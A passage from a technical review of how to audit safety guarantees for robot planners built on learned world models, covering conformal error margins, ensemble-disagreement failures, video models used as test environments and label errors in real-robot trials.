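Mittal and Gupta partly remedied this by using importance sampling weights, which gave more weight to calibration cases that would be more common after the change. This brought coverage back to 91.0% with exact weights and to 90.9% with weights from a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. However, the weighting reduced precision, because the 500 calibration cases then provided only about as much information as 73 unweighted cases. When they capped the weights at five to recover some precision, coverage dropped to 83.8%.

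Reweighting can't help with actions that never appear in the calibration data. The experiment also covered only single steps and a shift the researchers designed. The weights are much harder to estimate with a real planner, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says this difficulty has limited the use of such methods, particularly in high-dimensional spaces.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead widens the margin after each policy change, by the largest increase in error that the change could have caused. This requires a bound on how sensitive the errors are to the policy, which is hard to get for a large neural network.

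### JEPA-Shield

Kim and colleagues, who created VParkBench, built JEPA-Shield to park the benchmark's vehicles safely. JEPA-Shield plans with LeWorldModel but checks safety in physical units instead of in the latent state.

A small network, the motion predictor, converts the imagined latent states into positions and headings relative to where the vehicle is now. Another network turns the current camera image into a map of unsafe areas, which the planner treats as stationary. The planner can then lay the predicted path over the map.

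#### The error tube

The predicted path needs a margin at every step, and the margins have to hold together. Kim and colleagues therefore give each calibration trajectory a single score, its worst error at any step:

R = max over h and d of |true value − predicted value| ÷ σ(h, d)

Here h is the step, d is a coordinate such as sideways position or heading, and σ(h, d) is the largest error for that step and coordinate in the training data. Dividing by σ stops the last steps, where errors are largest, from dominating the score.

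The calibration used 1,000 trajectories and a miss rate of 5%, so q̂ is the 951st smallest score. At each step, the margin for each coordinate is q̂ × σ(h, d). Together, these margins form a tube around the predicted path. To take an invented example, if q̂ is 0.5 and σ is 40 cm for sideways position after three seconds, the tube extends 20 cm to each side at that point.

A tube matters most for the tractor-trailer. A small error in the predicted angle between tractor and trailer can put the back of the trailer far from its predicted position, so the planner has to check a much larger area than the trailer occupies, even on a nearly straight path.

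#### The backup manoeuvre

The backup manoeuvre is to stop. The shield starts with a plan that only stops the vehicle and checks that the plan's whole tube is safe. It then checks the first 0.2-second block of the proposed plan followed by a stop, then the first two blocks followed by a stop, and so on. When a version fails, the shield goes back to the last one that passed. The vehicle therefore always has a plan that is predicted to end with it stopped in a safe place.

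The shield applies this check to every plan the search samples. It also checks the final plan, which averages good plans and may itself be unsafe, as with SafeDreamer. The vehicle carries out one block of the result and then plans again.

#### What each part contributes

Kim and colleagues tested the planner without the shield, with the shield but no error tube, and with both. These are the shares of episodes that ended in successful parking:

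| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Reconstructed car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield, no error tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Shield and error tube | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full method had no violations in any setting. Without the shield, 34.4% of tractor-trailer episodes were unsafe. With the shield but no tube, violations occurred in the car and tractor-trailer settings, so the tube prevents some violations that the backup manoeuvre alone does not.

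A more cautious planner can park successfully more often because an episode with a violation doesn't count as a success. For the tractor-trailer, the full method reduced unsafe episodes from 33 to 0 out of 96. Successes rose from 58 to 79, and safe failures rose from 5 to 17. So there was some stalling, but successful parking made up most of the increase in safe episodes.

#### What the guarantee covers

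Kim and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the vehicle will satisfy the constraints with at least 95% probability if it follows a plan the planner returns.

The calibration trajectories used recorded actions from an expert or another controller, not plans that JEPA-Shield chose. The proof assumes that the chosen plan is exchangeable with these trajectories, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is an additional assumption. They don't report coverage for the planner's own plans, so the obvious test for an auditor is to measure it.

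The guarantee also applies only at the ends of the 0.2-second blocks. It says nothing about the path between them.

The guarantee assumes that the vehicle follows the plan to the end without replanning, but in the experiments it replanned after every block. In one example, the tractor-trailer took 25.4 seconds to park, which required 127 plans. If each had a 5% chance of leaving its tube, about six would leave, and the guarantee would put no useful limit on the risk for the whole episode. Leaving the tube doesn't necessarily mean hitting something, and replanning corrects many errors early, which probably explains why the results were so much better than the guarantee. The absence of violations is therefore evidence about the test scenarios, with an upper bound of 3.1% on the violation rate in each setting, but it doesn't confirm the 95% guarantee.

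The tube covers only errors in predicted motion. If the second network leaves a parked car off the map, the vehicle can hit that car even if every tube is correct. The proof assumes that the map never makes a situation look safer than it is.

An auditor can investigate all of this without retraining anything, because Kim has released the trained models, controller settings and parking scenarios in *JEPA-Shield runtime assets*.

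### SLS²: margins in latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the margins in latent space. Its planner, SLS², doesn't need the robot's physical position, which is useful for objects like rope that are hard to describe with a few coordinates.

For each calibration step, they take the difference e between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder produced from the next image. A network estimates the typical shape of these errors as a matrix Σ, and the score is:

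r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

This score is lower for errors in directions where the model is often wrong. The conformal margin on r gives an ellipsoid of likely errors around each predicted latent state.

The ellipsoid covers only one step of a plan, so Nath and colleagues divide the allowed failure rate by the number of steps. For example, a 10% failure rate over ten steps leaves 1% for each. The planner then calculates how errors from earlier steps could build up and how much the robot's feedback could correct them. The result is again a tube. The planner keeps the whole tube within the region that the calibration data covered and out of the latent states that a safety classifier marks as violations.

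The planner was tested in simulation with about 35 start and goal positions per task. The comparison planner has the same safety classifier and stays in the same region, but has no tubes.

| Task | Constraint | Safe, no tubes | Safe, SLS² | Safe and reached the goal, SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | Limit on a joint's angle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | Gripper stays below 9 cm | 31% | 94% | 94% |
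| Two arms moving a rope | Avoid an obstacle | 69% | 100% | 89% |

The tubes made a large difference on the two harder tasks and none on the easy one. Even with no violations in 35 trials, the true violation rate could be up to about 8%. The test in which real robot arms moved a rope used the version of the planner without safety constraints.

SLS² has the same weakness as JEPA-Shield, since its proof assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by varying the starts and goals in the calibration data. This helps with unfamiliar places, but not with the planner's tendency to pick plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

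Latent margins also give no warning of a puddle that the encoder leaves out of every image. The safety classifier offers some protection, because Nath and colleagues set its threshold using images of violations. If many of those images contain puddles that the encoder drops, the classifier will score them as safe, and the threshold will rise until the planner rejects nearly everything. The planner would then be safe but useless, like the controller that would not pour rice. If the calibration images contain no puddles, the classifier offers no protection against them.

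### When several models agree and are all wrong

Both planners fix the size of their margins before the robot starts. A common way to adjust caution during a run is to train several versions of the dynamics model, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), researchers usually take agreement among the predictions as a sign that the model matches reality. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) applies this idea in a filter called UNISafe, which uses conformal prediction to set a limit on disagreement and treats anything above the limit as unsafe.

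*When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, shows that UNISafe's disagreement score can miss a change in how a car moves. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simple simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The score barely changed when the car entered the patch, and it stayed below the limit until the car crashed. They also mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the patch and normal ground.

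The ensemble's members had trained only on data from the car at normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. Disagreement between members can reveal where the training data is insufficient to determine an answer, but here the data clearly supported a single prediction that was no longer correct.

Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its caution by comparing the safety value it predicts with the target used to train that value. The car crashed with this filter too, because both numbers came from the same faulty world model and were consistent with each other while the car was heading for the obstacle.

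Other studies have found similar problems with disagreement:

- In a driving simulator, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* tested disagreement as a warning of obstacles and got an AUROC of 0.52, which is about the same as guessing.
- *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random.
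- *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot world model whose ensemble members share most of their network. Training the members separately roughly halved their overconfidence, but their ranges still contained the true outcome only 15% of the time at 100 steps, when they should have contained it 68% of the time.

High disagreement can still be useful, especially near the training data, but treating low disagreement as evidence of safety is a mistake.

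### Margins that respond to observed errors

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of the next image. In the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The filter turns the errors into a margin with adaptive conformal inference, which updates the allowed miss rate after every step:

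αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. λ controls how fast the margin adapts. The next margin is roughly the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of the errors so far.

Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so over time the miss rate settles at about 20%.

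The filter then searches the latent states within the margin for the one with the worst safety value, and a backup policy takes over if that value is too low. The robot thus acts as though the model is wrong in the most dangerous way that its recent errors make plausible. Cao and Bansal cap the margin because a very wide search would include latent states that don't correspond to any real situation. At the start of each run, the filter has no errors to learn from, so it sets the margin at the cap.

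#### The simulated arm

They next tested the filter in ManiSkill on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. In some tests they deliberately made the model inaccurate by changing the length of its time step or giving it images that were two or four steps old.

Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With the deliberate errors, it had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures in that test, but only because it often stopped the robot from finishing. The predictions in its ensemble disagreed frequently on this more complex task, which made UNISafe too cautious with the arm, although it had been too permissive with the car.

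The adaptive filter also stalled more often under the deliberate errors. Cao and Bansal attribute the stalls to the policy that normally controls the arm, which had not learned to resume the task after the filter pulled the arm back.

#### The 480 hardware runs

A real Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 recorded arm movements that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, using each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter would make the failed movements succeed without making the successful ones fail.

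In normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the adaptive filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while ACoFi and a filter with no adaptation rescued few. When the images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the adaptive filter rescued twice as many as the next best filter.

The old images show why ensemble disagreement is an unreliable warning. Disagreement rose in response to the jerk because the action was unfamiliar. An old image looks ordinary, so nothing about it would raise disagreement, even though it no longer showed where the tomato was.

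UNISafe may look better in these runs than it would in use. Replaying fixed movements can't show whether a filter would trap the robot in a cycle of stopping and starting, as happened in the simulation.

#### What adaptive margins guarantee

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need exchangeability. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most:

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) ÷ (Tλ)

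With Cao and Bansal's settings, this is 17 percentage points after 100 steps (about 7 seconds on the real arm) and 1.7 points after 1,000 steps, so the guarantee is weak for short tasks. It also allows all the misses to come at the worst moment, such as when the robot reaches the vase.

The cap on the margin weakens the theorem's bound further and makes it depend on exchangeability again, because the researchers chose the cap from calibration trajectories. They had only 30 of these for the hardware runs. The theorem then guarantees that, in at least 75% of trajectories, the error exceeds the margin in no more than 45% of steps, plus the allowance for short runs. This bound is very loose, and it covers latent errors rather than constraint violations such as spilled tomatoes. Cao and Bansal say that the method has no formal safety guarantee and that recovery movements missing from the calibration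 data can break the exchangeability assumption.

The filter also can't react to an error until it detects one. This works for a slippery patch some distance from an obstacle, but it wouldn't help if the first detectable error were the violation itself, such as a wheel going over the edge of a step.

### Four tests for an auditor

#### Coverage on the plans that the planner chose

The auditor saves each chosen plan with its tube, replays the whole plan from the saved state, and records whether the robot stayed inside the tube at every step. Using one plan per episode keeps the trials close to independent. The auditor also replays recorded expert actions from the same starting states for comparison. If coverage is 95% for the expert's actions and 80% for the planner's, the planner's choices have broken the guarantee.

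Suppose the planner claims that 95% of its plans will stay inside their tubes, and the auditor replays 500 plans. If the claim is true, about 25 should leave their tubes. With a calibration set of 1,000 cases, 36 or more would leave by chance less than 5% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the claim is false for this planner.

The auditor should also calculate coverage separately for narrow gaps, open spaces and other recognisable situations, and publish the lowest figure as well as the average. The report should include the width of the tubes, because a tube as wide as the room would have perfect coverage.

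For a planner with a separate obstacle map, the auditor can compare the map with the simulator's true obstacle positions in the same replays. If a collision happens inside a correct tube, the error is probably in the map.

#### Coverage when the world changes

A simulator makes it easy to repeat the test with less friction, a heavier load or delayed images. Increasing each change gradually shows how far conditions can drift before coverage drops below the claimed rate. Users need to know this limit because a large enough change will make a fixed margin fail.

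For an adaptive margin, how quickly it adjusts matters more than its average miss rate. The auditor can introduce a change partway through an episode that pushes the error outside the margin, count the steps until the margin contains the error again, and check whether a violation happened first. Some of these changes should come early in the episode, when the filter has few past errors to use. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, about two thirds of violations on a Point robot task happened in the first 300 steps of an episode for most of the margins tested.

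If the planner relies on an ensemble, the log should include the ensemble's disagreement score. The auditor can then calculate how well the score separates plans that stayed in their tubes from plans that left them, with and without each change. The slippery car example suggests that a score that works well under normal conditions may not work when conditions change.

#### Violations between checkpoints

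A VParkBench vehicle can travel up to 30 cm between checks. A point on its bumper moving in a straight line can therefore cut up to 15 cm into the square corner of an obstacle and still be outside the obstacle at both checks.

The auditor can find these cases by applying the violation rule at every physics step of the replay and counting the plans that break it only between checkpoints. If there are any, the planner needs more frequent checks or a wider margin. In this example, an extra 15 cm around each obstacle would be enough for straight-line movement.

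#### The rate of stalling

Wider margins leave fewer acceptable plans, and a robot that never moves will pass the other three tests, so this test checks for stalling. It needs closed-loop runs because stalling builds up over repeated decisions. The auditor records how many safe failures occur, how often the backup takes over, and how long the robot then takes to start moving again.

The auditor should run the planner at several margin widths, including zero. If violations stop at half the calibrated width and success falls at wider margins, the full margin may do more harm than good in those scenarios, although it could still be necessary in rarer ones. The auditor should also check where the robot stalls, because seventeen safe failures in the same narrow bay mean that the planner can't park there, whereas the same number spread across every layout is an inconvenience.

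## Using a learned video model as the test environment

A hand-built simulator records true constraint violations, but its images don't look like the robot's real surroundings. To improve them, someone has to model every object, and matching the images to a real camera can take months. Some researchers therefore replace the simulator with a video model trained on recordings of real robots. The model generates what the camera would see after each action.

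This video model is also a world model by the definition used so far, so auditing a planner with such a model means checking one world model's predictions against another's.

### How a test in generated video works

The test starts from one photograph of a real scene. The robot's policy picks an action, the video model generates the next few frames, and the policy uses those frames to pick its next action. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. A world-model planner could replace the policy, although the main studies test policies that turn images directly into actions.

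Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, first tried this on LIBERO, where they could check the results against the simulator. They tested the OpenVLA policy, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions. The first row below shows their results for the original policy, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | True success | Success in generated video |
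|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5% | 42% |
| Slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| More noise | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise | 0% | 12% |

The video model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but it scored the first one higher than the original policy, which actually succeeded about seven times as often. The noisy policies' scores have standard errors of about 15 percentage points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even so, the test failed to detect a very large difference. Quevedo and colleagues think the video model is more likely to generate false successes when actions are unlike those in its training data.

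*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues) later extended the method to policies for real robots. In the published version, success rates in generated video correlated with real ones at 0.78. The video model also preserved the rankings of different policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints.

#### WorldEval

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a large video model on 1,400 real robot recordings. The model receives the written instruction and the policy's internal representation of its upcoming actions, rather than motor commands. Across three tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.942 for the video model, compared with 0.411 for a hand-built simulator of the same robot.

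That is a large advantage, but the main comparison covers only four policies. With so few, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would correlate above 0.9 about 5% of the time. Larger comparisons have since found similar agreement. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard.

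Li and colleagues also present their system as a safety detector. Their evidence is one case in which a real robot suddenly raised both arms and the generated video collapsed into a mosaic. They suggest that the video model could not interpret the policy's badly learned representation. If so, the mosaic indicates an unfamiliar input, and a familiar movement that sweeps a glass off a table might still produce a clear video.

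#### The Veo study

The study most relevant to safety is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They compared eight policies on five tasks, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes but underestimated their success rates.

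To test unfamiliar scenes, the team used an image editor to change the background, add soft toys as distractions, or add a new object for the robot to handle. They then built matching scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the predicted and real effects of these changes correlated at 0.86.

The safety test used the same editing method. The team generated scenes with hazards and kept those in which neither the picture nor the instruction alone was enough to identify the safe action. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

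This is good evidence that generated video can reveal unseen dangerous behaviour. The team published examples but no detection rate, so it's unclear how much of that behaviour the method finds. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Li and colleagues and the Gemini Robotics team also measured the mean maximum rank violation, which penalises putting policies in the wrong order:

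MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrongᵢⱼ )

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wrongᵢⱼ is 1 if the video model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 30%, and score 50%, 55% and 20% in generated video. The video model puts the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.2, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

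Neither this measure nor correlation shows whether the violation rates are accurate. If three planners have real violation rates of 2%, 4% and 8%, and generated video gives 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, even though the test understates every planner's rate by a factor of ten. A developer could use these results to pick the safest of the three planners, but not to decide whether it is safe enough.

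The correlations above are also for task success. None of these studies measured how well violation rates in generated video match real ones, and the judging method may be poor at detecting violations. WorldGym's released code gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each video. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the test with a newer judge but keeps the same three frames. These may be enough to see whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but they could easily miss an arm that brushed a hot pan at frame 10.

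### The test's verdict is another prediction

Wang and colleagues found in their survey of simulators that a video model, unlike MuJoCo, usually has no record of positions and contacts. The auditor therefore has to infer the violation from generated images, and the result can be wrong because the video is wrong or because the judge misread it.

#### Real misses and imagined grasps

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated video is wrong. They recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers, and gave seven video models the same starting images and recorded actions. In the main test recordings, about 40% of the attempts failed, so a model couldn't do well by always showing success.

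In one case the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the model's video showed it picking the fruit up. Across one robot's recordings, the best model matched about 73% of the physical outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60% over complete episodes of about two minutes. The other models matched 51% to 56% in the first 30 seconds and 33% to 42% over complete episodes.

Duan and colleagues also scored how closely the arm and the handled object followed their real paths, on a scale from 0 to 100. The small version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm but 45.4 for the object. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object. Every model scored higher for the arm than for the object, with every type of robot and with human hands.

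This matters because many violations depend on what happens to the object. A video model with these scores might be adequate for checking whether an arm enters a forbidden area, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the arm knocks over a vase.

The benchmark's scores seem sound. When people compared pairs of generated videos with the real recording, they agreed with the benchmark's rankings 88% to 93% of the time.

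#### Actions that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for invented successes more directly in *MiraBench*. They took actions that complete a task and changed them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They define optimism bias as the share of these cases in which the generated video still shows success. They found the bias in all 12 model configurations they tested. Better-looking video was not a reliable sign that a model followed the actions it was given.

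They suspect the training data, because robot recordings mostly show successes. Their hypothesis is that the probability of a generated video is roughly a product of two parts:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The first part reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the second reflects the particular action. Suppose the scene alone makes success nine times as likely as failure, while a weak grip makes failure three times as likely as success. Multiplying these odds makes success three times as likely as failure, so 75% of the videos would show the robot succeeding.

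Yang and colleagues assumed that the changed actions would fail and didn't run them, but that assumption can be wrong. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of changes at various strengths and ran the changed sequences in LIBERO. In one group of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore be correct, although this doesn't explain the invented grasps in WorldOracle, where the real outcome was recorded.

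#### When the tester and the planner share an error

Xu and colleagues kept the sequences that really failed and used them to test two types of model. Cosmos Policy predicts how well actions will turn out and can plan with those predictions. It gave 79% of 484 failed sequences a value above 0.5 on a scale where successes should score high, and it separated failures from successes no better than chance. Ctrl-World generates video for testing policies. In 27 of 30 failed cases, its predicted ending was closer to a successful outcome than to the real one.

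An auditor could easily use the second model to check a planner built on the first. Suppose a planner wrongly accepts 10 of 100 dangerous plans, and the video model also misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, the video model should expose about 9 of the planner's 10 mistakes. If both were trained on the same successful recordings and miss the same plans, the video model exposes none of the mistakes, and the planner's missed-violation rate appears to be zero. Xu and colleagues tested the two models on different failures, so their results don't show how often both would miss the same one.

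In the most extreme case, the auditor uses the planner's own world model as the test environment. If the random draws and cost function are also the same, every cost gap is zero, however dangerous the plans are.

More varied training data can help a video model predict success more accurately. On a real arm moving a cup, Xu and colleagues' model showed 27 of 30 failures as successes after further training on successes alone. When they added altered action sequences that they had run, including those that failed, two separately trained copies made that mistake in 10 and 12 cases. The method in *DreamTrue* (2026), which also trains on alternative actions, cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

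A fall in optimism can be misleading, though. On a group of longer LIBERO tasks, Xu and colleagues' repaired model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.4% of successes, so it had not learned to tell the two apart. An audit of a video model therefore needs known successes as well as known failures.

Scores from a video model can also become less reliable when developers use that model to train or choose planners. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained in generated video may learn to exploit flaws in the video. Choosing the best of many planners by their scores in the same video model also leads to the optimizer's curse again, because the highest score tends to overstate the planner's true performance.

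### A ladder for deciding when to trust the test

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of evidence for a video model used as a test environment. They adapted the levels from standards for conventional simulators, and a model must pass each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What the developers must show |
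|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable over time |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions produce suitably different videos |
| L2: envelope-declared | The reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the system refuses to judge cases outside them |
| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the video model or the policy caused a failure |
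| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Results in the video model predict real results within the stated conditions |

Only L4 makes a result count as evidence of safety. Levels L0 and L1 support no such claim.

L2 addresses a gap in the training data. A driving model learns mostly from recordings of people driving normally, which include few examples of a car swerving towards a wall. A planner under test may choose that action, and the video model then has little basis for predicting what happens. The noisy OpenVLA policies show why refusing to give a score matters, since the video model scored them when it should not have.

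#### The test on two driving models

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 driving clips with a commanded manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and used a separate network to estimate the car's path in the generated video.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Version of FVD more sensitive to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
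| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) compares statistical features of generated and real video. Vista's video was closer to real footage on both versions of FVD, but Epona followed the commands better on every measure. Both passed L1 because they matched the command more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight manoeuvres.

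That is a lenient standard for a safety test. Even Epona showed the wrong manoeuvre in nearly half of the videos, so a planner that brakes correctly could appear to hit the car in front. The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of a typical US lane. A four-second manoeuvre would also last longer than either model remains usable.

Neither model reached L2, because Oefinger and colleagues measured only how long each model followed commands. They did not compare the models' responses with real physics or test whether the models could refuse unfamiliar cases. The comparison covers one pair of models with different designs and training data, so it shows that realism and following commands do not always go together, but not how often this happens.

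The ladder also has weak points. Oefinger and colleagues suggest ensemble disagreement as one tool for detecting unfamiliar cases, but it failed to detect the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's experiment. For L4, Oefinger and colleagues ask for a correlation between generated and real results, which can be high even when the generated violation rates are ten times too low. A safety audit should also require the rates to match.

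L3 may be the hardest level to reach with a learned video model. In a physics simulator, replacing the planner's imagined future with the true one is a good way to find the source of an error. A video model can't provide the true future for this test because the video it generates is also a prediction.

### Reconstructed scenes with a physics engine

A program can also reconstruct a real place from a recording, using Gaussian splatting, as in VParkBench's car park, or a similar method called neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A physics model then moves the objects in the reconstruction.

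This setup suits an audit because the reconstruction supplies the appearance and the physics model supplies the positions. The auditor can therefore read collisions directly from the simulated state instead of inferring them from the picture. The auditor can also measure errors in appearance by rendering the scene from a viewpoint in the original recording and comparing the result with the recorded image.

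A third option uses a learned video model to generate the images but keeps the conventional simulator. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), OmniDreams generates a car's sensor images inside a simulator called AlpaSim, which handles the traffic and physics. The generated image might leave out a pedestrian who exists in the simulator. The planner would then hit someone it could not see, but the simulator would still record the collision, and comparing the image with the stored positions would show the cause.

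A reconstruction can look realistic and still have the wrong physics. A recording shows what a floor looks like, but someone still has to measure or guess how slippery it is. Reconstruction also works best for places that stay as they were in the recording. If the robot opens a cupboard that was closed throughout the recording, the recording doesn't show what is inside.

### What each kind of world can be used for

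| | Ranking planners | Proposing dangerous cases | Supplying the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated video | Yes, if real trials support the ranking for similar planners | Yes, with a separate check of each case | No |
| Reconstructed scene with physics | Yes, for tasks the physics model handles well | Yes, mainly variations on the recorded place | Yes, for events covered by the physics and the cost rule |
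| Generated images over a physics simulator | Yes, if the images match the simulator's state | Yes, including new weather, lighting and textures | Yes, on the same condition as a reconstructed scene |

Rankings from generated video are most useful during development, when a team wants to know which of twenty checkpoints to test on a real robot. They are less reliable for a new planner that moves differently from those in the original comparison. This could affect a planner that takes unusual routes to avoid hazards, even if it is the safest of the group.

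Fully generated video has an advantage over the alternatives for dangerous cases because an auditor can add a hazard by describing it. The video doesn't have to be right every time, since a false alarm only takes time to check. But a search that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety, because a model that tends to show grasps succeeding when they would really fail may also leave out spills and breakages.

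In the laptop and scissors example, after the generated video reveals the problem, an auditor can rebuild the scene in a physics simulator, write a rule for contact between the lid and the scissors, and replay the planner's chosen plan. If the lid hits the scissors, the simulator records a true violation to compare with the planner's prediction. If it doesn't, the video may have been wrong, or the rebuilt hinge may close differently from a real one. Repeating the test on a cheap broken laptop would help determine which.

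## Carrying the audit over to real robots

A simulator can record whether a closing laptop lid hits a pair of scissors, but in a real trial somebody has to measure the violation with sensors or judge it from video, and either method can be wrong. Real trials are also slow, they can break things, and a real robot can't return exactly to a saved state. Simulated trials are easier to run, so the practical problem is how to use a small number of real trials to check and correct a large number of simulated ones.

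### Measuring violations without the true state

Violations involving the robot's own body are the easiest to measure. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot that had to keep its joints away from their limits. The cost was 1 at any step in which a joint went beyond 75% of its limit in either direction. They chose this constraint because the robot's joint sensors are accurate and their readings need no further estimation.

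In another test, motion-capture cameras around the room tracked the position and orientation of a remote-controlled race car. The obstacles stayed in known places, so the car's position was enough to show a collision. Its speed was less certain because it was calculated from the positions and smoothed to reduce noise, and smoothing can hide a short burst of speed.

Violations that involve other objects or people usually need more than one kind of measurement:

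| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sensors | Joints too close to their limits | Anything outside the robot |
| Force and torque sensor at the wrist | Hard contact by the gripper or tool | Contact by the elbow, gentle contact, which object the robot touched |
| Motion capture | Entry into a zone, excess speed, coming too close | Objects without markers, markers hidden from the cameras, whether two nearby surfaces touched |
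| Thermal camera | Overheated surfaces | Heat inside or behind an object |
| Touch sensor on a finger | Contact and slipping at that finger | Contact anywhere else |
| People labelling video | Spills, breakages, a startled person | Hidden or very brief contact, anything invisible |

Some sensors give false alarms. For example, a wrist sensor registers a force when the arm swings a heavy tool, even if the tool touches nothing. To check whether a robot disturbed a vase, an auditor might combine the wrist sensor with a marker on the vase and a video of the trial. The clocks for these recordings need to agree, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres during a 50-millisecond offset.

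At least one measurement should contain information the planner doesn't have, like the infrared labels in the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues. If the labels had come from the colour camera, the planner and the labels could have missed the same overheating.

#### How label errors distort the scores

Label errors can greatly distort an audit's results when violations are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, 400 led to a violation, and the planner had classified 96 of those as safe, a missed-violation rate of 24%.

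Suppose a sensor detects every violation but also gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. The false alarms add about 95 violations among the plans the planner accepted and 1 among those it rejected. The log now has 496 violations, of which the planner seems to have missed 191. The missed-violation rate appears to be 38.5%, and the violation rate among accepted plans appears to rise from 1% to 2%.

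An error that the sensor shares with the planner has the opposite effect and can make the planner look much safer than it is. If the sensor has no false alarms but overlooks half of the 96 violations that the planner missed, the missed-violation rate appears to be 48 out of 352, or 13.6%.

If the sensor's error rates are the same for every plan in a group, the auditor can correct that group's violation rate:

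true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of real violations that the sensor detects, and f is the share of safe cases in which it gives a false alarm. The auditor can estimate s by staging violations, such as pushing the gripper into the vase, and f by running passes that are clearly safe. But 300 safe passes without a false alarm only show that f is probably below 1%, so f could still be as large as the violation rate. With about a hundred real trials, having two people check every recording is better than relying on the correction. If they disagree about a trial, the auditor can calculate the scores both ways.

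### What the safety standards say about contact

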